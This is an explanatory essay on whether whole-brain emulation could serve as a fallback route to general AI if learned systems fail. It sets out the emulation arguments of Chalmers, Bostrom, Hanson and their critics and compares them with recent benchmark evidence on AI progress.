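# Whole-Brain Emulation as a Fallback Route to Embodied General AI

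## What a brain emulation is and what the fallback claim says

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Popular writers often call it "uploading". Nobody has built such a model of a human brain. Neuroscientists want one as a test bed for studying memory and disease, and some enthusiasts want one to outlive their bodies. It could also be a route to general AI, meaning an AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do.

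Most work towards general AI goes into learned systems, whose abilities come from training on data or by trial and error. The fallback claim holds that emulation could deliver general AI even if learned systems and every other approach fail. An unsigned essay from Jerónimo Martins, a Portuguese retail group, states the claim plainly. It argues that general intelligence is possible in principle because evolution has already produced it in humans, and that "if everything else fails", people may be able to simulate a brain's detailed behaviour in a computer. The essay is undated, but the techniques it lists predate today's large language models, so its account of what AI cannot do is old. By October 2025, Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, credited language models with surpassing people at many cognitive tasks. This progress does not refute the fallback claim, which applies only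 if learned systems fall short of general AI.

The probability that emulation adds is therefore a product:

P(added) = P(other approaches fail) × P(emulation succeeds, given that they fail)

As a made-up example, someone who assigned 20% to the first factor and 10% to the second would value the fallback at two percentage points. The second factor can differ considerably from the overall chance that emulation ever works, because whatever stops learned systems might also stop emulation.

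### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branching dendrites carry signals from other neurons to the cell body, and its axon carries signals away. Neurons signal to one another at junctions called synapses. A synapse's strength is the size of the response that a given incoming signal produces in the receiving cell, and brains learn partly by changing these strengths. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them.

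The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay on emulation at human scale. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that it has 100 trillion or more synaptic strengths, or over a thousand per neuron. The true figure may be several times higher, since the Asimov Press essay implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron. A connectome records which neurons connect to which. As a table with a row and a column for every neuron, a human connectome would have nearly 10²² entries, almost all of them empty. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000 and a mouse about 70 million. Researchers have complete connectomes of the worm and the fly, but not of the mouse or the human.

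### From a brain to a running model

The usual proposal has four steps. The first, preserving and scanning the brain, destroys the original. After death, technicians chemically fix the tissue to keep its fine structure intact, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section in enough detail to show individual synapses.

In the next step, tracing, software aligns the images into a single volume, follows each neuron's branches from section to section and marks the synapses, while people correct its mistakes. The software must also identify cell types and estimate the strength of each connection. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the result as an inventory database, with an entry for every object in the brain that lists its properties and connections.

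The third step turns that inventory into a program. Each neuron becomes a set of numbers describing its current state, plus a rule for computing its next state from the signals that reach it. A very simple rule adds up the inputs and makes the neuron fire when the total passes a threshold. The computer applies the rules to all the neurons, moment by moment, and the brain's behaviour has to emerge from these updates. A wiring map does not supply all the parameters the rules need, so Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add a stage before the scan in which the activity of neurons is recorded in living animals, both to set the model's parameters and to check its predictions. Recording was not among the 2008 plan's three main capabilities, which were scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording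 every neuron in a mammalian brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, so most of a human model's parameters would have to come from the brain's scanned structure.

Finally, the model needs a body. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, a body simulator turns the emulated brain's motor signals into muscle contractions, an environment simulator calculates the effects, and sensory signals flow back to the brain. A robot can replace the simulated body. Either way, the result is an embodied agent, one that senses and acts through a body. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a basic emulation could run only briefly with little simulation of a body or environment, because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

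### Emulation against simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following the 2008 roadmap, distinguish emulation from simulation, although the two words are near synonyms in everyday usage. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce their causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

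Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let it produce outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and outputs G(X(t)), simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. A computer can therefore qualify without its memory resembling brain tissue, as long as each of its states corresponds to one state of the brain.

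The definition is too strict if taken literally, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might equally well have done.

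Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, its answer will most likely be plausible but made up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it, and a fuller record would still not contain enough. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that a recording of a whole lifetime's experience would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, so that is about two bits per synapse, with nothing left to specify which neurons each synapse joins.

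Large language models are simulations in this vocabulary, and Schons classes them that way. The Asimov Press essay, a companion to the same project, rejects the term "brain simulator" for them because their architecture differs so much from a brain's. The two texts differ only in wording, since both say that such models do not copy the brain's inner workings. A simulation that did most of people's cognitive work would be general AI whatever went on inside it, so the label does not determine whether a system is general AI.

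### How much detail counts

The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" relies on a large assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. The assumption is that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, a model can ignore everything smaller and still get the larger behaviour right. Computers have this property, which is why one machine can emulate another by tracking bits and not electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains lack it too, they accept that emulation would be severely limited or infeasible.

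They list eleven candidate levels of detail, from high-level information processing down to quantum interactions. An informal poll at their 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of spiking neurons, through the electrical properties of cell membranes, to the concentrations of small molecules inside cells. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough. Two others suspected that early emulations would have to track the states of protein complexes, or even their positions in the cell. The poll recorded only the opinions of invited experts, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the level of detail needed as an open question.

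They do propose a minimum standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation, to separate emulations from mere simulations. How faithful a model is to the animal is a separate, quantitative question. The project's website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*) gives the criteria in plain words. Schons uses a more demanding list for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation.

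| Feature | Minimal emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at synaptic level | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | At least a point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape | Detailed model with many compartments per cell |
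| Timing | Scale of neuronal spiking | Milliseconds |
| Growth and pruning of connections | Not listed | Complete |
| Chemical modulation of activity | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

A model with fixed connections could meet the minimal criteria in the middle column and yet be unable to learn a new job, an ability that most definitions of general AI require. The fallback claim therefore needs something closer to the right-hand column, at least for learning.

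"Whole brain" has its own threshold, which the full report sets at 90% of the target brain's neurons and the website sets at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Under the 90% threshold, a model of a human brain could leave out 8.6 billion neurons and still count as whole.

Neuron count is the easier test to pass. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model of the human brain with all 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave the neurons an average of only 600 synapses each. The Asimov Press essay calls this the closest anyone has come to a human brain model. By the criteria in the table, it is a simulation because no synaptic-level connectome constrains it.

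### A generic brain or a particular person

An emulation can be useful without being the person whose brain was scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible degrees of success. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and a full capacity to learn. An individual emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain. They place two separate outcomes beyond these. One is a model that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some normally human job, and the other is a model that counts as a continuation of the original person.

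The fallback claim needs only a generic emulation, provided that it can learn. The Jerónimo Martins essay moves directly from general AI to virtual immortality, but immortality depends on the right memories and a contested philosophical view of personal identity, which cognitive work does not require. The scan can therefore preserve less of the donor. If an emulation lost its donor's childhood memories or had a different temperament, the donor would not have survived, but the emulation might still be a good engineer.

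Emulating a generic brain is easier than copying a particular person, but by less than it first appears. A brain with a general capacity to learn and no acquired knowledge would need years of upbringing, at least in simulated time, before it could do a professional's work. Preserving an adult's skills would avoid that delay, but skills, like memories, depend on the fine pattern of synaptic strengths. Anyone who wants a competent worker soon after the emulation starts running therefore has to meet many of the requirements for copying a particular person, though not prove that the copy is the same person.

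### The idea before and after 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts gradually taking over the functions of the brain. It later appeared in fiction, notably in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and gives them new bodies. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm's nervous system, the first connectome of a whole animal. Moravec's book *Mind Children*, published in October 1988, popularised a scenario in which software replaces a conscious brain neuron by neuron. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) adapted material from the book. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful technical analysis. He predicted that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away".

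Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to build human-level AI, which is close to the scenario in the fallback claim. He expected cheap copying to drive wages down while total wealth rose.

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. To make its plan refutable by experiment, it states its assumptions and proposes testing emulation first on a simple organism such as the worm, then on an insect or snail that can learn, a small mammal, a large mammal and finally a human. It also notes that AI might overtake emulation and remove some of the reasons for pursuing it. Progress has been slow. Working models of worms, fish larvae and flies exist, but Schons considers none of them fully accurate biologically, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly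 on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

### What people disagree about

Supporters of the fallback claim argue that copying a working brain avoids the need to discover how intelligence works. Others expect learned systems to reach general AI first, which would make the fallback unnecessary. A third group would train artificial networks to match recorded brain activity as well as behaviour, without copying any one brain. The strongest sceptics doubt that even an excellent scan would yield a working mind.

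Much of the argument depends on questions that evidence can inform: whether anyone can scan and trace an entire human brain, whether a wiring diagram contains enough information to reproduce behaviour, whether an emulated brain could control a body, and how much it would cost to run compared with a learned system. The last dispute is about when an emulation could exist and which failures of learned systems it would cover.

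## The case for copying the brain if other approaches fail

Human brains already do the cognitive work that general AI would have to do, so a good enough copy of one should do it too. Every argument for emulation as a fallback starts from this premise, but the conclusions differ in strength. Some supporters claim only that emulation is possible. Others add that it needs no theory of intelligence, so researchers could succeed at it even if every attempt to design or train a mind had failed. The boldest supporters predict that emulation will arrive before designed AI.

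### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument from possibility step by step. He counts a system as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether machines can be conscious. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
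2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Organs other than the brain appear to fit this definition, and he sees little evidence that the brain is an exception. Some critics, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, accept that the brain is a mechanism but deny that an ordinary computer could reproduce it. Chalmers answers that if the brain relies on non-algorithmic processes, engineers could build artificial devices that use them too. AI would then still be possible, but the fallback claim requires a program running on a computer, and such a device would not be one.

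The third premise is true almost by definition. Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to replicate the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. Anything that behaves roughly as people do has human-level intelligence by his measure. A model that contained every neuron but behaved like a patient in a coma would not refute the premise, because he would not call it an emulation.

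Most of the risk is therefore in the second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes to any desired accuracy, and that simulating a machine's microphysics is one way to emulate it. This shows at most that some possible computer could emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom start from a similar principle, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can compute every function that a physical system can. They warn that the thesis, even if true, does not make the computation feasible. Chalmers also argues that science has gradually improved people's ability to simulate biological machines, with no obvious limit. This is better evidence that people could emulate a brain in practice, but such progress can continue for a very long time without reaching a human brain.

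The phrase "absent defeaters" narrows the conclusion. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a ban on the research would count. Technical failure would not, because if people proved unable to scan a whole brain, the second premise would be false. Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity never existed.

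Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers's wider argument for superintelligence, pointed out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, the conditions that would prevent it. The same is true of emulation, and one defeater, disinclination to build it, is a serious possibility. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, which would leave investors little reason to finish one. The fallback claim covers cases in which purpose-built AI has fallen short of general AI, so investors would have more reason to pay for an emulation. They might still have little reason if the incomplete systems already did most of the work that customers wanted.

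Chalmers doubts that emulation alone leads beyond the human level, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a closer copy of the brain. To get something more intelligent, people would have to run the copies faster, combine them in large groups or modify them. A fallback route to general AI doesn't need to go beyond the human level, so this limit is not an objection to using emulation as one.

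### Several routes at once

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, makes a broader argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes several routes to intelligence far beyond the human level, including AI, emulation and the enhancement of human brains, and argues that having several makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If route i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the routes succeed or fail independently, then:

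P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If emulation and two other routes each had an independent 30% chance of success (a made-up figure), the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66%. Without emulation, it would fall to 51%. Emulation would therefore add about 15 percentage points, which is its own 30% chance multiplied by the 49% chance that the other two both fail. If all three routes always succeeded or failed together, emulation would add nothing.

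Bostrom's list also overstates the number of routes to general AI, because he is listing routes to superintelligence, and some of them involve enhancing people. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he suggests that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to enhance human biological cognition first. Cleverer researchers would make the other routes more likely to succeed, but they would not be AI. Bostrom is also doubtful about some of the routes. In a passage reproduced in *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he argues that using implants to make healthy people substantially more intelligent would be far harder than using them to treat patients.

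Chalmers supports the other routes with a separate argument from evolution. He argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The Jerónimo Martins essay uses the same fact to introduce emulation, but the fact better supports training and artificial evolution, because evolution did not make the first human brain by copying one. The existence proof for emulation is the brain itself, a physical object that already has the required abilities and that people can take apart.

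### Copying without a theory of intelligence

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying the brain could work even if years of trying to design or train a mind had failed, because copying requires a different kind of knowledge. Its builders need to know the brain's components and the rules for updating them, but not why a particular piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if the brain combines the features of an object into a single concept through synchronised oscillations, a correct model of the neurons and their connections would produce those oscillations even if nobody knew that they mattered.

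Software works this way. A computer can run a compiled program whose algorithm nobody understands, because engineers know exactly what each machine instruction does.

The less builders understand about how the brain works, the more computing power they need to emulate it. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom note that coarse models, which represent whole brain functions, require the most understanding and the least computation. Fine-grained models need less new understanding, because basic mechanics is well understood, but far more computation, because a brain contains a vast number of molecules. Builders who don't know what a circuit does can model its cells, and if they can't summarise what the cells do, they can model the cells' chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom also claim that emulation is easier to plan, since it appears to have a well-defined goal, whereas AI research has no clear measure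 of its distance from success.

Bostrom writes in The Conversation that emulation would take "very sophisticated technologies, but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Eth (2017) reaches a similar view in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* by comparing emulation with neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular brain. Emulation needs less conceptual understanding than neuromorphic AI, but more knowledge of details and probably more hardware.

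Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation needs some functional understanding, because researchers must recognise which data are relevant and test the resulting model. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, has come to think that it needs a great deal. In a podcast interview, he called it somewhat naive to think that knowing the mechanisms and scanning enough would produce a working brain, an idea he had once emphasised more himself. That idea presumes that researchers have collected the right data, turned them into the right parameters and chosen the right model, and each of these steps requires testing. To test a model of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, they must already understand fairly well how a human hippocampus works.

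Koene still believes that researchers could copy a person without understanding everything about that person. They would learn how human brains work in general, and the scan would supply the individual's details. This helps people who want to copy themselves more than it helps the fallback claim, because the fallback needs only a generic brain. On his account, copying requires the general understanding.

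Builders also need to understand the brain to decide what to leave out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), the neuroscientist says that nobody can yet put a limit on how much biological detail might matter to how the brain performs tasks. He thinks many common simplifications rest more on habit than on solid science, and that it is dangerous to simplify a mechanism before understanding it. The alternative is to model everything, which may require a prohibitive amount of computing power.

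If emulation requires this much understanding, that understanding may be enough to build AI without an emulation. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes expects that people working towards emulation would learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms to build brain-like AI, and that somebody would build it before an emulation was ready. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he tentatively associates the opposing view with Hanson and a researcher known as Davidad. Bostrom also thought that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly warns that solving anything from 5% to 95% of the problems would advance AI capabilities without delivering an emulation, though the percentages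 are guesses because nobody has a complete list of those problems.

Koene's and Byrnes's views together imply that emulation could serve as a fallback only under narrow conditions. Researchers would have to understand the brain well enough to validate a copy, but not well enough to build brain-like AI, since that would mean another approach had succeeded. The software analogy suggests that this is possible, because someone can know how to run a program without knowing how it works. But engineers have complete documentation for their processors, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable for neurons. A forecaster who cares only about whether general AI arrives can welcome the spillover, but should credit it to brain-inspired AI and not count it again as a success for emulation.

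### Hanson's argument from many parts

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Good 99% Brains?*, gives a reason to expect emulation first. He treats the brain as a software system and measures a part's share of that system either by its lines of code, which roughly track how much understanding it embodies, or by the resources it uses, such as processing and memory. The two measures can differ greatly. A weather program may spend most of its running time in one short loop, while thousands of lines that read files and handle errors use hardly any.

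Hanson argues that brain volume measures resources rather than lines of code, because different regions have roughly similar levels of activity. Scientists probably understand the regions with the least code first, so understanding the easiest quarter of the brain by volume might mean understanding 1% of its code or less. Someone could understand 99% of the volume and still be far from building anything as useful as a whole brain. A copy includes the remaining parts whether or not anyone understands them. Hanson therefore thinks that the more parts a brain has, the less likely people are to understand them all before emulation becomes feasible.

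The argument rests on an analogy that, according to Hanson, depends on how much code the brain embodies. His opponents expect a concise, powerful theory of intelligence, which would mean relatively little code. He thinks the wide range of human abilities makes that unlikely, and concludes that "content matters more than architecture".

His reasoning also makes the standard for emulation stricter. He observes that removing the code that uses the fewest resources could severely limit a system's abilities, even if it cut resource use by only 1%. If he is right, a model that barely met the 90% threshold for a whole brain might lack much more than a tenth of the brain's abilities.

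Learned systems have since undermined Hanson's conclusion about timing. He compares two ways to obtain the brain's content: people can understand it and write it, or they can copy it. Training is a third way, in which engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the system learns its content from data. A reader commenting on Hanson's post objected that the real rival to emulation was a well-chosen learning algorithm fed large amounts of data, not hand-written code. Large language models now support that objection, since their developers did not first have to understand how the brain does the same tasks.

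Hanson's premise has held up better than his conclusion. Language models owe their range to an enormous amount of learned content, much as his slogan would suggest, and no concise theory of intelligence preceded them. His argument could become strong again if learned systems stalled because the available data contained too little information about something evolution built into the brain. People would then have to understand the missing parts or copy them, which is the choice he described. His argument would not help if learned systems stalled for lack of computing power, since an emulation needs computing power too.

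The speed of AI progress has also affected supporters of emulation. The Asimov Press essay cites it as a reason to be "less certain" of an earlier assumption, and stresses emulation's value as a scientific tool. It suggests researchers could study nature's solutions to computational problems and run some experiments digitally before trying them on living subjects. Those uses could sustain the research even if nobody needed it as a route to general AI, which would make disinclination a smaller threat.

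### How copying compares with other routes

Before large language models became prominent, the machine-learning researcher Clune (2019) drew the opposite lesson from a premise much like Hanson's in *AI-GAs*. He defines general AI roughly as AI at least as smart as humans. He argues that most of his colleagues are on a "manual path", discovering the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and that they must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of these blocks into a single machine. He finds this daunting because the blocks interact unpredictably and the result would be very hard to debug. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the architecture, the learning rules and the training environments automatically. The history of computer vision supports him. Researchers first wrote vision programs by hand, then designed the features and let software learn how to use them, and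 from about 2012 trained entire systems that performed better.

Clune's comparison includes copying brains as a third route, called the "mimic path". He gives it one paragraph near the end and names Henry Markram's Blue Brain and Human Brain projects as its best-known examples. He thinks it deserves support because people would want to know how human intelligence works even if another route had already produced general AI. He does not expect it to be the fastest route, and he does not count it as a major one because the people committed to it also have other goals.

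Clune's main objection to copying the brain faithfully is that it gives up the efficiencies of abstraction. Even if a simple artificial network could do the job of a column of cortex, the mimic path would still reproduce the column in full detail, which takes more computation. This objection is strong in a race to build general AI first, but weaker when copying is a fallback, because if every other approach has failed, nobody has found a set of abstractions that works. His other objection is that it is hard to build instruments that can reveal what happens inside a living brain, and that remains true whether or not learned systems succeed.

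| Author | Routes compared | Judgement on copying the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning, direct programming | Can reach human level, but may not lead beyond it |
| Hanson | Emulation and AI built from an understanding of the brain's parts | Likely to come first |
| Eth | AI built from scratch, neuromorphic AI, emulation | Needs more detail and fewer concepts than neuromorphic AI |
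| Clune | Manual path, AI-generating algorithms, mimic path | Worth pursuing, but unlikely to be fastest |

None of these comparisons includes an estimate of how likely emulation is to succeed if the other routes fail. Eth comes closest to addressing which would arrive first. He notes that Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by emulations, implicitly assumes that emulation arrives long before AI built from scratch otherwise would have. For that to happen, emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers and transform the economy before any other kind of general AI appeared, even with some emulations working to build one. The fallback claim does not need this assumption, because emulation can arrive late as long as no other general AI has arrived before it.

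### From possibility to a date

The argument from possibility allows emulation to arrive very late. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries, so his second premise would hold even if people could not emulate a brain until 2250. His more specific estimates covered human-level AI by any route. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades and put its probability before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He also had the impression that most neuroscientists thought forecasts based on brain emulation were too optimistic, including Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030.

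To estimate when emulation could arrive, Sandberg and Bostrom propose choosing a level of detail, working out the scanning, storage and computing it needs, and projecting when those resources will be available at a given price. This gives the earliest date at which the resources would suffice, and its accuracy depends on the choice of level. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many futures with varying assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

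Forecasters have to estimate separately whether emulation is feasible and when it would arrive if it is. A forecaster who gave it a 50% chance of being feasible, and a 40% chance of arriving by 2064 if feasible, would put the chance of emulation by 2064 at 20%. Chalmers's argument can raise the estimate of feasibility by removing objections in principle, but the timing depends on how soon people can scan brains, interpret the scans and afford the computers.

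## The case that learned systems will get there first

Many people expect learned systems to reach general AI first, in which case emulation would add nothing to the chance of achieving it. They argue that engineers don't need to copy the brain's design, and that companies can sell a half-finished learned system but not a half-finished emulation. Both arguments are older than today's language models, so we can test them against the record of the past few years.

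### Aeroplanes and birds

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler expects machine intelligence to develop as flight did. Birds proved that flight was possible and inspired people to attempt it, but engineers did not scan them or take the details of their designs from them. He adds that water filters are not scanned kidneys, solar panels are not much like leaves, and submarines are not much like fish. He predicts that other intelligent machines will arrive well before emulation becomes feasible, and that few people will then want to pursue emulation, just as few want to build aeroplanes with flapping wings.

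Tyler disputes Hanson's prediction that people will scan a brain and run it on a computer before any other route works. He doesn't object to using the brain for clues. Hanson's prediction is bolder than the fallback claim, which assumes that the other routes have failed.

The analogy is also limited because aeroplanes do only part of what birds do. An aeroplane carries hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly, but it cannot perch on a twig or find its own food. Engineered machines often surpass nature at a few tasks and are not built to do the rest. The aeroplane is therefore good evidence that machines can do valuable cognitive work without copying a brain, but weaker evidence that they will do most of the cognitive work people do.

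Tyler also rejects the comparison between emulating a brain and running a compiled program. Programmers write an emulator only because it is simpler than the programs it will run. In a brain, he argues, most of the complexity lies in the small-scale parts and the environment, and the large-scale structure mostly organises itself from them, so the emulator would be the hard part. The objection is strongest against an emulation that must keep learning. A scan records the structure that development has produced, so a model that ran briefly without changing could omit the rules that built that structure. An emulated worker learning a new job would need at least the rules of plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns.

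He grants emulation one advantage, that a copied brain is already educated. He thinks this matters little, because a learned system can train at high speed on internet data or in a virtual world. He makes an exception for the controller of a real robot, which has to practise at the pace of the physical world. If he is right, emulation's head start would matter most for controlling bodies.

### Money and people

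Customers pay for robots with very narrow abilities, such as warehouse arms that can only move goods from one container to another, and a developer can use that income to fund the next model. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the warehouse robotics market at $10–15 billion a year, growing by 15–20% annually, and the market for robot cleaners and lawnmowers at another $10 billion. Most of these machines have limited autonomy, so the figures are better evidence of demand than of learning.

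A model of half a brain would not do half a worker's job. Tyler thinks emulation is unlikely to attract funding because it does not work and so has no applications. This goes too far, since partial emulations could still be useful to science, as the Asimov Press essay argues. But laboratories pay much less for research tools than companies pay for labour. Tyler also doubts that the richest buyers want the finished product. He expects search companies and hedge funds to prefer a very large system with superhuman abilities to one human-sized agent, and he thinks nobody would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wanted a different career.

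Some of the investment in learned systems is based on expectations rather than revenue. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains general-purpose robot models, was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion with no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Investors could in principle fund emulation on the same basis, but they have not done so on anything like this scale. The company hoped to raise at least $1 billion, about twice what the world spends on basic neuroscience in a year, if the estimate in State of Brain Emulation Report 2025's *Press & Media* (2025) is right. That estimate comes from a project that wants to attract funders, and it presumably defines basic neuroscience narrowly.

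Brain simulation has had one large budget of its own, roughly €1 billion over a decade for the European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013. The project took up goals related to those of Blue Brain, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 concedes that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

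The difference in staffing is just as large. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that with fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation, one person's arrival or departure can change the field's direction. A single large AI company employs more people than that. If learned systems stalled, investors could move their money to emulation within months, but the field would need years to train enough people to use it well. The imbalance therefore lowers both the chance that other approaches fail and emulation's readiness if they do, which are the two factors in the fallback calculation.

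### Progress in software

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The company's Claude Mythos later reached 16 hours.

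The recent figures are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little data for estimating an upper limit.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different complaint. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the main problem with generative AI has been reliability, and that a chart requiring only 50% success does not address it. A simple model shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose that a system's chance of going wrong is the same in every hour of a task. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

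P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

With a 16-hour horizon, the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR's 80% figure for Mythos is four hours, close to what the formula predicts. The 14-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR has not published horizons at 99%.

Models do worse on real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI and Google have released data on how often their models complete tasks that their own staff assign. From these data, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

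Part of this gap comes from how the two kinds of data measure time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist might finish the same job up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times too long. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to features of the tasks that could explain some of the rest. METR can score every task automatically, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. Real jobs often differ in all these ways, and their goals can change during the work.

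METR has since tried to compare the cost of research done by models and by people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is more cost-effective only below that budget. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a recent record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. People had needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Newer models have been released since the test.

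Despite these limits, AI is improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted held-back data and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

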